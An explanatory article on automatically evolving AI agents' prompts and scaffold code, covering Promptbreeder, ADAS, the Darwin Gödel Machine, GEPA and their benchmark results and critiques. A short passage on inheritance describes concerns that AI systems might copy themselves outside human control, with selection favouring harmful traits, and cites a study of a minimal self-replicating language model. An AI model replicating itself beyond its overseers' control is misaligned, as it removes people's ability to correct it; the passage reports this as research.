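# How AI agents' prompts and code have been evolved in Promptbreeder, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine

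## What it means for an agent's prompts and code to evolve

Evolving AI agents means improving them automatically. A program makes many modified copies of an agent, tests each copy and builds further on some of them. The copies differ in their written instructions and program code, but the underlying language model stays the same. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved the instructions that precede a question. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) evolved whole agents written as programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from an agent that edits its own code.

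### Models, scaffolds and agents

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change. By itself, it keeps no memory between requests and cannot open files or run programs. To do these things, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts (written instructions) that accompany each request, the tools the model can call, and the program code that controls the order of steps. An agent is a frozen model together with its scaffold.

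van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write this as a sum, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where "harness" is another common name for the scaffold. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the scaffold further into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

Suppose a shop's software leaves the last item off every invoice, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model a description of the fault, the location of the code and instructions for running the tests. The model replies with a command to list the files, and the scaffold runs it and returns the list. The model then requests the file that adds up invoices, finds a loop that stops one item early and writes a corrected file, which the scaffold saves. Then the tests run. If one fails, the scaffold sends the error message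 back to the model and the cycle continues. This takes only two tools, one to run commands and one to view and overwrite files, and the first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine had just those two.

The repair changes the shop's software and leaves the agent as it was. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a correct fix establishes a result for one task, but the agent has changed only if something persists and affects how it handles later tasks. If a programmer sees the agent rewrite a thousand-line file to alter one line, and gives it a new command that replaces a single passage, every later repair will go differently. The systems in this field produce, test and pass on edits like this one to the agent's own files.

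### Three conditions for evolution by selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin summarized evolution by natural selection in three principles: individuals in a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists variation, inheritance and reproduction among the conditions, and adds that the cycle has to repeat to explain adaptation. None of Lewontin's principles mentions genes or living things, so one can ask whether text files meet them.

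A language model produces variation by taking a parent, which is an existing prompt or agent, and writing a changed version, the child. Unlike biological mutations, which arise regardless of whether they would help, these changes are often informed by a record of the parent's failures. They still meet Lewontin's requirement for variation, which is only that individuals differ.

Lewontin's third principle concerns the inheritance of fitness, which here depends on an agent's test results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor system, borrows two terms from genetics, calling an agent's source code its genotype and its test results its phenotype. A child begins as a copy of its parent's files, and computers copy files almost without error, but the child can still lose the parent's advantage if one new line breaks something or if the parent's high score was luck. Heritability here means the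 share of a parent's measured advantage that reappears in its children.

The experimenters supply the unequal reproduction. Their program runs the test, records the score, chooses which variants become parents and starts the next round. Fitness, which in nature means success in leaving descendants, becomes mainly a test score, so the process is closer to pigeon breeding than to natural selection. An agent may write its successor's code, but it doesn't decide whether it will have a successor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents can't edit the procedure that chooses parents. *HarnessBank* (2026) explicitly separates the editable part of the scaffold from a fixed kernel that may hold the evaluation code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further than most by letting agents rewrite the component that generates improvements, but it kept the evaluation fixed and,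 in the main experiments, the procedure for choosing parents as well. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes the general point that, at least at first, humans decide which AI systems get computing resources, and therefore which lineages (chains of parents and children leading back to the first agent) grow.

### Genetic algorithms and the trouble with random code

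Computer scientists were imitating natural selection long before language models existed. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions and scores each one. It replaces some of the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones, and repeats this for many generations. Changing one candidate to make a new one is called mutation, and combining two is called crossover. Promptbreeder uses one of the simplest versions, the binary tournament, which draws two candidates at random and overwrites the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other.

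When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming, and it has worked poorly on large programs. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) review the reasons in *Evolution through Large Models*. A random change to code often alters the program's behaviour drastically, whereas a small random change to a neural network's weights usually alters its behaviour only a little. Researchers also had to specify by hand which functions and variables evolution could use. A language model trained on code can instead generate changes that imitate the deliberate edits of human programmers.

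### From proof to testing

An older idea of self-improvement did not use selection. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software, a problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the initial software and the goal. A typical goal is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life at T:

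u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and its environment. The searcher systematically generates pairs, each with a rewriting program and a candidate proof. It looks for a proof that running the program now gives a higher u than leaving the software as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the program, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. A system that can change the part that produces its changes is called self-referential.

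If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The value of leaving the software unchanged therefore includes the value of anything the machine might find later, so a proof that rewriting now is better also proves that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber derives from this that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

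He also notes that even a machine with unlimited computing power would pass over some good rewrites, because Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A realistic machine would pass over many more, because it would run out of time or memory before it could prove them useful.

For agents built on language models, proving that a change helps becomes difficult much sooner. Zhang and colleagues point out in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that even a seemingly useful tool, such as one that runs tests, may not help a coding agent. Its benefit depends on how the model was trained and on the setting, and a tool tuned to one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms for deducing how a very large network reacts to a new tool description, and nobody has such axioms. So Zhang and colleagues replaced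 the proof with an experiment: make the change, run the changed agent on a set of tasks, and look at the score.

A score is much weaker evidence than a proof. It covers only a sample of tasks, and the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Schmidhuber's proofs take later rewrites into account, whereas a score measures what an agent can do now and is at best indirect evidence about its descendants. A search guided by scores can also get stuck on a variant that beats all similar ones but is still far from the best. Partly for this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier variants and can return to any that still has tasks left to solve.

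### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Five of them recur in this field:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems.
- MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) has problems of the same sort in several languages.
- ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), by François Chollet, shows a few pairs of grid patterns and asks for the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule.
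- SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to repair faults reported in real Python projects. Human reviewers filtered the tasks to remove unsolvable ones, and tests that the agent cannot see decide whether a repair works.
- Polyglot contains programming exercises in Python, C++, Rust and other languages, most of which call for new code in a single file.

Hu and colleagues ran the agents they evolved for ARC on GPT-3.5, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The difference in score between the first agent and a descendant is more informative when both use the same model. Even that difference can mislead if it is measured on the tasks that guided the search, because the descendant may have adapted to those tasks in particular. A held-out test avoids this problem by using tasks that play no part in choosing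 variants.

### From 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 Lehman and colleagues had a language model write the mutations for Python programs that design simulated walking robots, starting from one mediocre design. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) placed several parents in one prompt so that the model's output would combine them. Promptbreeder followed later in 2023 and ADAS in 2024. *CoTrace* (2026) places both in a progression from single prompts through multi-stage pipelines to whole agents in code. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, evolved programs that solve mathematical and computing problems. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 as extending the same cycle of generating, evaluating and retaining to agents themselves. Several successors followed in 2026, including *Hyperagents* in March. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*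 (2026), Group-Evolving Agents pools the records of two parents before making a change. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, which appeared in August, compares how several agents handled the same task. *RobustSGPO* (2026) credits three more systems, Meta-Harness, AHE and Self-Harness, with establishing scaffold evolution beyond the rewriting of prompts. By the autumn researchers were also checking the earlier results. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) re-analysed the released logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran four evolution methods under common conditions.

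### Can the changes be inherited and accumulate?

The main question in all this work is whether changes outside the weights can be inherited and accumulate. Changes are inherited if children keep their parent's advantage along with its text, and they accumulate if the advantages of successive steps add up along a lineage. A search can produce a high-scoring agent without inheritance or accumulation, because the best of enough independent variants of the first agent will probably score well, through good design or luck.

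Wang and colleagues applied their four methods to two scaffolds and two benchmarks, which gave sixteen lineages, and ran the first and final agents of each lineage eight times on every task. The average success rate rose in eleven lineages. But all sixteen final agents solved some tasks that the first agent had never solved in eight attempts, and never solved others that the first agent had solved at least once. In one lineage, the success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points even though the final agent failed every attempt at ten tasks the first agent had solved. Chance probably accounts for part of this turnover. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has only a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so two sets of eight attempts by the same agent would also differ on some tasks. Still, a lineage can lose old abilities as it gains new ones, even when its average rises.

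People ask the question partly because they worry that AI systems might copy themselves without human control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* starts from the concern that selection among such copies could favour traits that harm people. Self-copying has already been shown on a very small scale. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a minimal language model that copies itself and passes variations on to its copies, so it meets two of the Darwinian requirements, inheritance and variation. To look for the third, selection, the researchers deliberately built a model that copies itself poorly and let it evolve in a population.

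If a large model copied itself, retraining its weights would take far more compute than rewriting its prompts and code. If the gains from such edits accumulate, a population of copies could adapt without anyone training a new model, but if they fade after a step or two, the copies' abilities would stay close to the original model's.

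## Evolving prompts in Promptbreeder

Promptbreeder, a program from Google DeepMind, searches for good task-prompts, the instructions that accompany a question. By 2023 researchers knew that the wording of these instructions could greatly affect a model's answers. For example, adding "Let's think step by step" to a question leads many models to write out their reasoning and answer more accurately. People had found phrases like this by trial and error. Promptbreeder automates that process and also rewrites the instructions it uses to change the task-prompts.

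### Units and the first population

Promptbreeder copies, changes and scores small bundles of text called units of evolution. A unit usually contains two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt, which is an instruction to the model for rewriting a task-prompt. The model receives the question with the first task-prompt and writes out its working. It then receives that working with the second task-prompt and gives its final answer. Fernando and colleagues took this two-step pattern from Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written method in which the model makes a plan before solving the problem. In the few-shot version, each unit also contains two or three correct solutions, which the model sees as worked examples.

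The experimenter supplies a short description of the problem, which for GSM8K was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". Promptbreeder also starts with a list of mutation-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and a list of thinking styles, which are general advice such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" To make a task-prompt, the program draws an entry at random from each list, joins both to the problem description and has the model continue the text. Some of the first GSM8K prompts were sensible, such as one that recommended turning the words into equations, while another read "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

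### One generation

The population has 50 units. In each generation the program pairs them at random, and each pair competes in a binary tournament. The model answers 100 randomly drawn training questions with each unit's prompts, and the share of correct answers is that unit's fitness. The winner stays, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the loser. The basic mutation is

P' = LLM(M + P)

where P is the parent's task-prompt, M is the mutation-prompt, the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and P' is the model's reply.

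Fernando and colleagues illustrate this with a few GSM8K units. To make one, the program sent the model "Let's think step by step", "Change this instruction to make it more fun" and the problem description, and the model replied "Make up a systematic answer that makes you look quite clever". Suppose this unit is compared with another, whose task-prompt is "Draw a diagram representing the math problem" and whose mutation-prompt is "Mutate the prompt with an unexpected twist". In the illustration, the first unit's fitness is 0.2 and the second's is 0.4, so the second wins. The program then puts the winner's mutation-prompt in front of its task-prompt and sends both to the model. The reply might be, to invent an example, "Draw the problem as a treasure map and follow it to the answer". This new task-prompt and a copy of the winner's mutation-prompt form a unit that replaces the loser. In the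 next generation, parent and child both face new opponents on new questions. If the treasure-map prompt lowers the model's accuracy, its unit will probably lose and be overwritten by another unit's child.

Chance often decides close contests because 100 questions are a small sample. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%. Scoring every unit on the same small set of questions would have given steadier results, but Fernando and colleagues thought the prompts might then generalize less well. After a run, which typically lasted 20 to 30 generations, they took the unit with the highest training score of the whole run and tested it on held-out questions.

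### The mutation operators

Promptbreeder produces each child with a mutation operator chosen at random. Fernando and colleagues sort the operators into five classes and say there are nine, although they describe ten.

| Class | Operator | How it changes a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order | Asks for a list of hints about the problem description and takes the first, ignoring the parent |
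| | First-order | Applies the mutation-prompt to the parent's task-prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | Basic | Has the model continue a list of the population's task-prompts, in random order and without near-duplicates |
| | Rank and index | Does the same with the list in order of fitness |
| | Lineage-based | Has the model continue a list of the best earlier prompts in the unit's lineage, oldest first |
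| Hypermutation | Zero-order | Writes a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a thinking style, then applies it |
| | First-order | Rewrites the existing mutation-prompt, then applies it |
| Lamarckian | Working out to task-prompt | Infers an instruction from a correct solution |
| Crossover and shuffling | Prompt crossover | After another operator, with a 10% chance, swaps in a task-prompt from another unit, favouring high scorers |
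| | Context shuffling | Replaces worked examples with new correct ones |

The rank-and-index operator shows the model a list of prompts ordered by fitness, without numerical scores, because the model ignored scores in early tests. The model also tended to imitate whatever came last in the list, so the program lists the prompts from worst to best but falsely tells the model that they run from best to worst. This made the new prompts more varied.

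First-order hypermutation applies the basic formula one level up:

M' = LLM(H + M)

Here H is a fixed hyper-mutation prompt, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", and M' is the new mutation-prompt. The program immediately uses M' to rewrite the unit's task-prompt. Mutation-prompts have no score of their own, so they spread when the task-prompts in their unit win, even if they didn't cause the win. Hypermutation makes Promptbreeder self-referential, and average fitness fell on most datasets when Fernando and colleagues removed it.

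The Lamarckian operator infers a prompt from a correct solution. It is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the biologist who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. The program shows the model some correct working, adds that a friend produced it by following an instruction, and asks what the instruction was. In one example, the working contained four tips: read carefully, understand the terms, choose wisely and double-check. The model reconstructed the instruction as solving the question step by step, along with the same four tips. This operator matters most when the problem description is missing or misleading.

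Most mutations produce a child that scores no better than its parent. In a GSM8K run, the share of children that outscored their parents ranged from 6% for the Lamarckian operator to 42% for zero-order hypermutation. These failures do little harm because the parent survives and the next tournaments remove most of the bad children. If the population gets stuck on similar prompts, the program can add random characters to the model's input, penalize units that resemble each other, or make the model's replies more random.

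### APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt

Promptbreeder was one of several prompt optimizers of its time. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced another, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE gives a model some inputs with the right outputs, prompts it to suggest instructions that would produce those outputs, and keeps the suggestions that score best. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in a set of simple language exercises. APE can also generate variations on its best suggestions over repeated rounds, but Zhou and colleagues found that quality levelled off after three rounds, and they dropped the repetition. Fernando and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a loss of diversity, which Promptbreeder's larger set of operators is meant to prevent.

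OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives a language model one long instruction that lists earlier prompts with their scores, and has it write better ones. It then scores each new prompt, adds it to the list and repeats the process. On GSM8K, the resulting prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8%. *EvoPrompt* (2023) uses a language model to carry out the steps of two standard evolutionary algorithms on prompts. It starts from a population of hand-written prompts for the task, whereas Promptbreeder needs only a problem description.

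In all three of those systems, the rewriting instruction stays the same throughout the run, so an instruction that suits the task badly makes every child prompt worse. Promptbreeder, by contrast, can in principle replace a poor mutation-prompt.

### Results with PaLM 2-L

Fernando and colleagues ran their main experiments on PaLM 2-L, a Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions and simply continued whatever text it received. These are the GSM8K results for that model without worked examples:

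| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem description used as both task-prompts | 60.1% |
| Plan-and-Solve, improved version | 60.5% |
| 2,000 first-generation prompts, no evolution | 65.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 66.5% |
| APE | 77.9% |
| OPRO | 80.2% |
| Promptbreeder | 83.9% |

Fernando and colleagues' original results table also includes figures for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, copied from the Plan-and-Solve paper. Its GSM8K scores are between 56% and 60%, but they aren't comparable with Promptbreeder's 83.9% because Promptbreeder used a different model. Several of the same-model figures above appeared only in the 2024 conference version of the Promptbreeder paper.

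The lead over OPRO doesn't show that evolving the mutation-prompts helped, because the two systems differ in many other ways. The third row of the table is more useful for judging whether improvements accumulate. A Promptbreeder run makes about 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations, so the unevolved set contained at least as many attempts, yet evolution did 18.4 percentage points better on GSM8K. On the other seven datasets, its advantage was only 0.3 to 4.3 points. Even the GSM8K gain may not have come from many small steps, since the winning prompt was the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark, which a single mutation could have produced.

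For hate-speech classification, Promptbreeder evolved a different kind of solution, made up of two long prompts that define hate speech and list criteria for recognizing it. These scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The improvement seems to come more from accumulated detail, although we can't tell from the scores alone which sentences helped.

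Results also depended on the initial problem description. When Fernando and colleagues described GSM8K to the program only as "Write some text", the final accuracy was 66.6%, and with "Write a poem" it was 57.7%. The second run had started at 33.8%, so evolution regained much of the lost accuracy but never found prompts as good as those evolved from an accurate description. Promptbreeder also worked on two versions of GPT-3.5, where evolved prompts scored 65.5% and 63.9%, compared with about 53% for "Let's think step by step".

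### Prompt evolution in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are now out of date. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on an Apple computer. With a one-line instruction, the model solved 82.8% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Researchers still evolve prompts for such models, though the practice has changed.

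Much of the later work builds on or tests GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Most of Promptbreeder's operators show the model earlier prompts but no record of what went wrong. GEPA runs the parent prompt on a few training tasks, then shows a model the full record: the prompt, the reasoning, the tool calls, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The model looks for the causes of the failures and revises the prompt. If the child does better than its parent on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA picks parents from the prompts that hold the best score on at least one validation task, so a prompt with a mediocre average can still have children.

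One starting prompt told the model, in a single line, to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA turned it into about a page of advice. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should ask about the region.

With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 task attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used roughly 1,800 to 7,100. GRPO did better on the competition problems of AIME-2025, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. Agrawal and colleagues also tested the prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised that model's average by 9 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself,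 so most of the advantage came from advice that another model could use.

The gains are uneven on newer models. In tests by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% on MATH-500 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. DeepSeek's improvement came mainly from finishing its answers in a form the scoring program could read. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the prompt it started with. Agrawal and colleagues had reported a 20-point gain on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, but their system had to search for the documents, while Giummarra and colleagues supplied the relevant passages along with some distracting ones.

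Prompts can also grow longer without becoming more useful in general. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA in two phases to an agent that works in the command line. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and the new text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks. The prompt appeared to contain details of the first set of tasks, and performance on other tasks suffered.

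GEPA, like APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt, uses a fixed rewriting instruction. Other systems make the rewriting step more flexible. *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design* (2025) evolves algorithms together with the prompts that guide their mutation. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) replaces the single rewriting request with a coding agent that can search the run's history and test a change before submitting it.

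Tao, Wu and Wong (2026), in *SePO*, point out that even Promptbreeder has a fixed top layer, the hyper-mutation prompt H. In their system, one agent rewrites both the task-prompts and its own prompt. With DeepSeek-V3.2 answering the questions, it averaged 76.4% on five benchmarks, against 71.9% for a hand-written prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The two other optimizers tested, TextGrad and MetaSPO, scored slightly below the hand-written prompt, so automatic rewriting no longer reliably beats a simple instruction, at least on a model this capable.

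### The fixed procedure around the prompts

Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder evolves only the wording of prompts, not the procedure that uses them. Every GSM8K unit makes two requests, first sending the model the question with the first task-prompt, then sending the model's working with the second. A mutation can add an instruction to check the arithmetic, but it can't add a third request for that check or send the sum to a calculator. Those changes would require evolving the program code around the model.

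## Evolving whole agent programs in ADAS

Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, searches over an agent's entire program instead of only its prompts. Hu and colleagues use the name for a research area and call their own method Meta Agent Search. They describe any ADAS method by three parts. The search space is the set of agents the method can express, the search algorithm determines which to try next, and the evaluation function scores each one. The score is usually accuracy on validation questions, though cost, speed or safety could also count.

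A Python program can contain the same prompts as a Promptbreeder unit, but it can also send a question to the model five times, test the answers, discard those that fail and repeat until one passes. Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation given enough time and memory, so in theory the search space includes every possible scaffold. Code is also practical because language models are trained on a great deal of it, so they handle it better than a notation invented for describing agents.

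The drawback of searching all possible programs is that few of them are useful designs. *ADIAS* (2026), which describes a later system for interactive tasks, finds that unrestricted code search can produce better agents than restricted search but is much harder to optimize. ADIAS still allows any code, but steers the designer towards mechanisms that are likely to suit the task.

### Meta Agent Search

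In the original experiments, the meta agent that wrote the new agents used GPT-4o, and the agents themselves ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles routine jobs such as sending requests to the model. Each new agent consists of a single function, called "forward", which takes in a question and returns an answer. One iteration has five steps:

1. The program sends the meta agent the framework code, a description of the task, examples of common coding mistakes and the whole archive. The archive normally starts with hand-designed agents and their scores, five of them for ARC and seven for other tasks.
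2. The meta agent describes an idea for an "interestingly new" agent, names it and writes its forward function.
3. The meta agent reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough, and looks for errors and improvements. In the second it checks the code against the common mistakes again.
4. The program runs the agent on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
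5. The program stores the agent and its score in the archive.

One of the hand-designed agents, self-consistency, combines several independent answers, often by majority vote. Another, Self-Refine, has the model criticize and correct its own answer. A third, LLM Debate, has several copies of the model take different roles and respond to each other's answers.

Unlike Promptbreeder, Meta Agent Search has no tournaments and keeps every design in its archive, including bad ones. Selection during the search depends on how the meta agent responds to the scores in its prompt. A new design also has no single parent. It can take a loop from one earlier agent and an instruction from another, which makes ideas easy to combine but hard to trace when one of them contributes an advantage.

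### The ARC study

Hu and colleagues first ran 25 iterations on ARC, using easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five cells. The agents had to write a program that turns each input grid into the right output grid, and they could test it on the puzzle's examples. The validation set had 20 puzzles and the test set had 60, and each agent attempted every puzzle five times to reduce the effect of chance.

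A design from iteration 3 generated several answers, refined them and combined the best. Later designs often reused this pattern. Iteration 5 added diverse feedback on draft answers. Iteration 11 added simulated experts who judged particular qualities, such as simplicity, and iteration 12 added simulated human comments. These ideas did not bring high scores immediately, but the best agent combined all three. It drafts five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. A simulated human reviewer and experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity then comment on each program. After three rounds of revision, the model receives the three best programs and writes a final one.

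This history suggests that useful ideas accumulated, but Hu and colleagues did not remove the ideas one at a time to see whether the score fell. At least one part of the agent looks like a mistake, although the agent still ranked first. To avoid repetition, the code splits all the comments into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model revises each program using an unordered list of words.

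The best agent succeeded in 41 of 300 test attempts (13.7% ± 3.9 percentage points, a 95% interval), compared with 24 of 300 (8.0% ± 3.2) for self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent. The intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow, because their width matches 300 independent attempts and these were repeated attempts at 60 puzzles. Hu and colleagues also ran every design on the test puzzles and picked the top agents by those results, so the winner's score probably includes some luck. The winner can also make up to 41 requests to the model per puzzle, while self-consistency makes five or six, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

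### Reading, maths and science

Hu and colleagues then ran separate searches of 30 iterations on four other benchmarks. DROP tests reading comprehension, MGSM tests maths, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The DROP score is F1, which measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. All are held-out test scores with 95% intervals:

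| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO (prompts only) | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The gains in reading and maths are far larger than the confidence intervals, while those in the multi-task and science tests could be noise. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the harder questions, and a better scaffold couldn't supply it. In reading and maths, the model more often made mistakes that a well-designed procedure could catch.

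Starting the search with hand-designed agents did not always help. With an empty archive, the search reached 67.5% in maths, 14 points more than when it started with those agents. The reading score fell to 73.9, and the other two scores hardly changed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the search explored more widely in maths because it lacked familiar patterns. The difference could also come from chance in the search, which confidence intervals based on test questions don't measure.

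### Transfer to other tasks and models

To see whether the gains carried over to other benchmarks, Hu and colleagues took three of the best agents from the MGSM search and tested them, unchanged, on other tasks. On GSM8K, these agents scored between 64.5% and 69.5%, while the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6%. They also did clearly better than the hand-designed agents on GSM-Hard, which has harder problems of the same kind.

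The baselines in this comparison may have been unusually weak. A step-by-step prompt scored only 34.9% on GSM8K, whereas Fernando and colleagues measured about 53% for such a prompt on earlier versions of GPT-3.5. The ADAS framework requires the model to reply in a strict data format, which may have lowered the simple agents' scores. If so, part of the evolved agents' gains may have come from compensating for that format.

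Outside maths, the same three agents scored 70.4 to 71.9 on the reading benchmark DROP, beating the hand-designed agents but not the agent evolved for reading. They showed no clear gain on MMLU. On GPQA, all three scored below the best hand-designed agent, but the differences were within the noise.

Results across models were similarly mixed. Hu and colleagues moved the top three ARC agents from GPT-3.5 to three other models. On GPT-4o they scored 30% to 37%, compared with 23% for the best hand-designed agents. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one agent scored 48.3%, but the other two scored 38.7% and 39.7%, about the same as Self-Refine at 39.3%. The agent that had ranked first on GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three on every other model. It had led by only one point on GPT-3.5, so the original ranking was weak evidence that it was the best agent. Hu and colleagues think that stronger models need less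 elaborate feedback and benefit more from repeated refinement.

### Whether earlier designs help

Meta Agent Search is based on the assumption that the meta agent learns from the archive. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by varying which designs the meta agent saw. In the cumulative version, as in the original, it saw every earlier design. In the parallel version it saw only the seven hand-designed agents, so each new design started separately from the same point. In the evolutionary version it saw the seven highest-scoring designs so far. Each version ran three times for 30 iterations on the same four benchmarks, again with GPT-4o as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 running the agents it designed.

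| Designs shown to the meta agent | Average test score | Maths (MGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| None (best initial agent) | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| All earlier designs (cumulative) | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| Initial designs only (parallel) | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| Best seven so far (evolutionary) | 55.2 | 53.5 |

Showing the meta agent all its previous designs worked worse than hiding them all, and showing it only the best worked about as well as hiding them all. The evolutionary version had a small lead on the training questions but not on the test questions. Three runs may be too few to detect a small benefit. But new designs in the parallel version don't inherit from each other, so its success means that most of the improvement could have come from making many independent attempts and keeping the best.

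El and colleagues also checked whether different designs were good at different questions, in which case a program could choose the right agent for each question. But the designs tended to succeed on the same questions, especially in the evolutionary version. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since two agents that each answer most questions correctly must get some of the same ones right. Together, the 90 agents from three runs solved about 95% of the questions at least once, but this is weak evidence of specialization, because 90 random guesses on a four-option question would almost certainly include the right answer.

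Evolved agents cost money to design and usually cost more to run than hand-designed ones. El and colleagues compared the total cost per correct answer. Setting the two costs equal gives the number of questions, n, at which the design cost pays off:

n = D / (a × h − c)

Here D is the design cost, a is the evolved agent's accuracy, c is its cost per question, and h is the hand-designed agent's cost per correct answer. If a × h is no greater than c, the design never pays for itself. With the parallel version, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions for DROP and MMLU. There was no break-even point for the other benchmarks, or for any benchmark with the other two versions. This calculation treats all correct answers as equally valuable, so it understates the worth of an agent that solves problems a cheaper one can't.

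### AFlow and later comparisons

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) derives each new design from a single parent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possibilities and returns more often to promising branches. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, a program that specifies the sequence of requests to the model. AFlow picks one workflow as the parent, usually favouring high scorers, and has a language model change its code or prompts. It gives the model a record of which earlier changes to that parent helped or hurt. AFlow also supplies ready-made components, such as voting and reviewing, and scores every new workflow five times.

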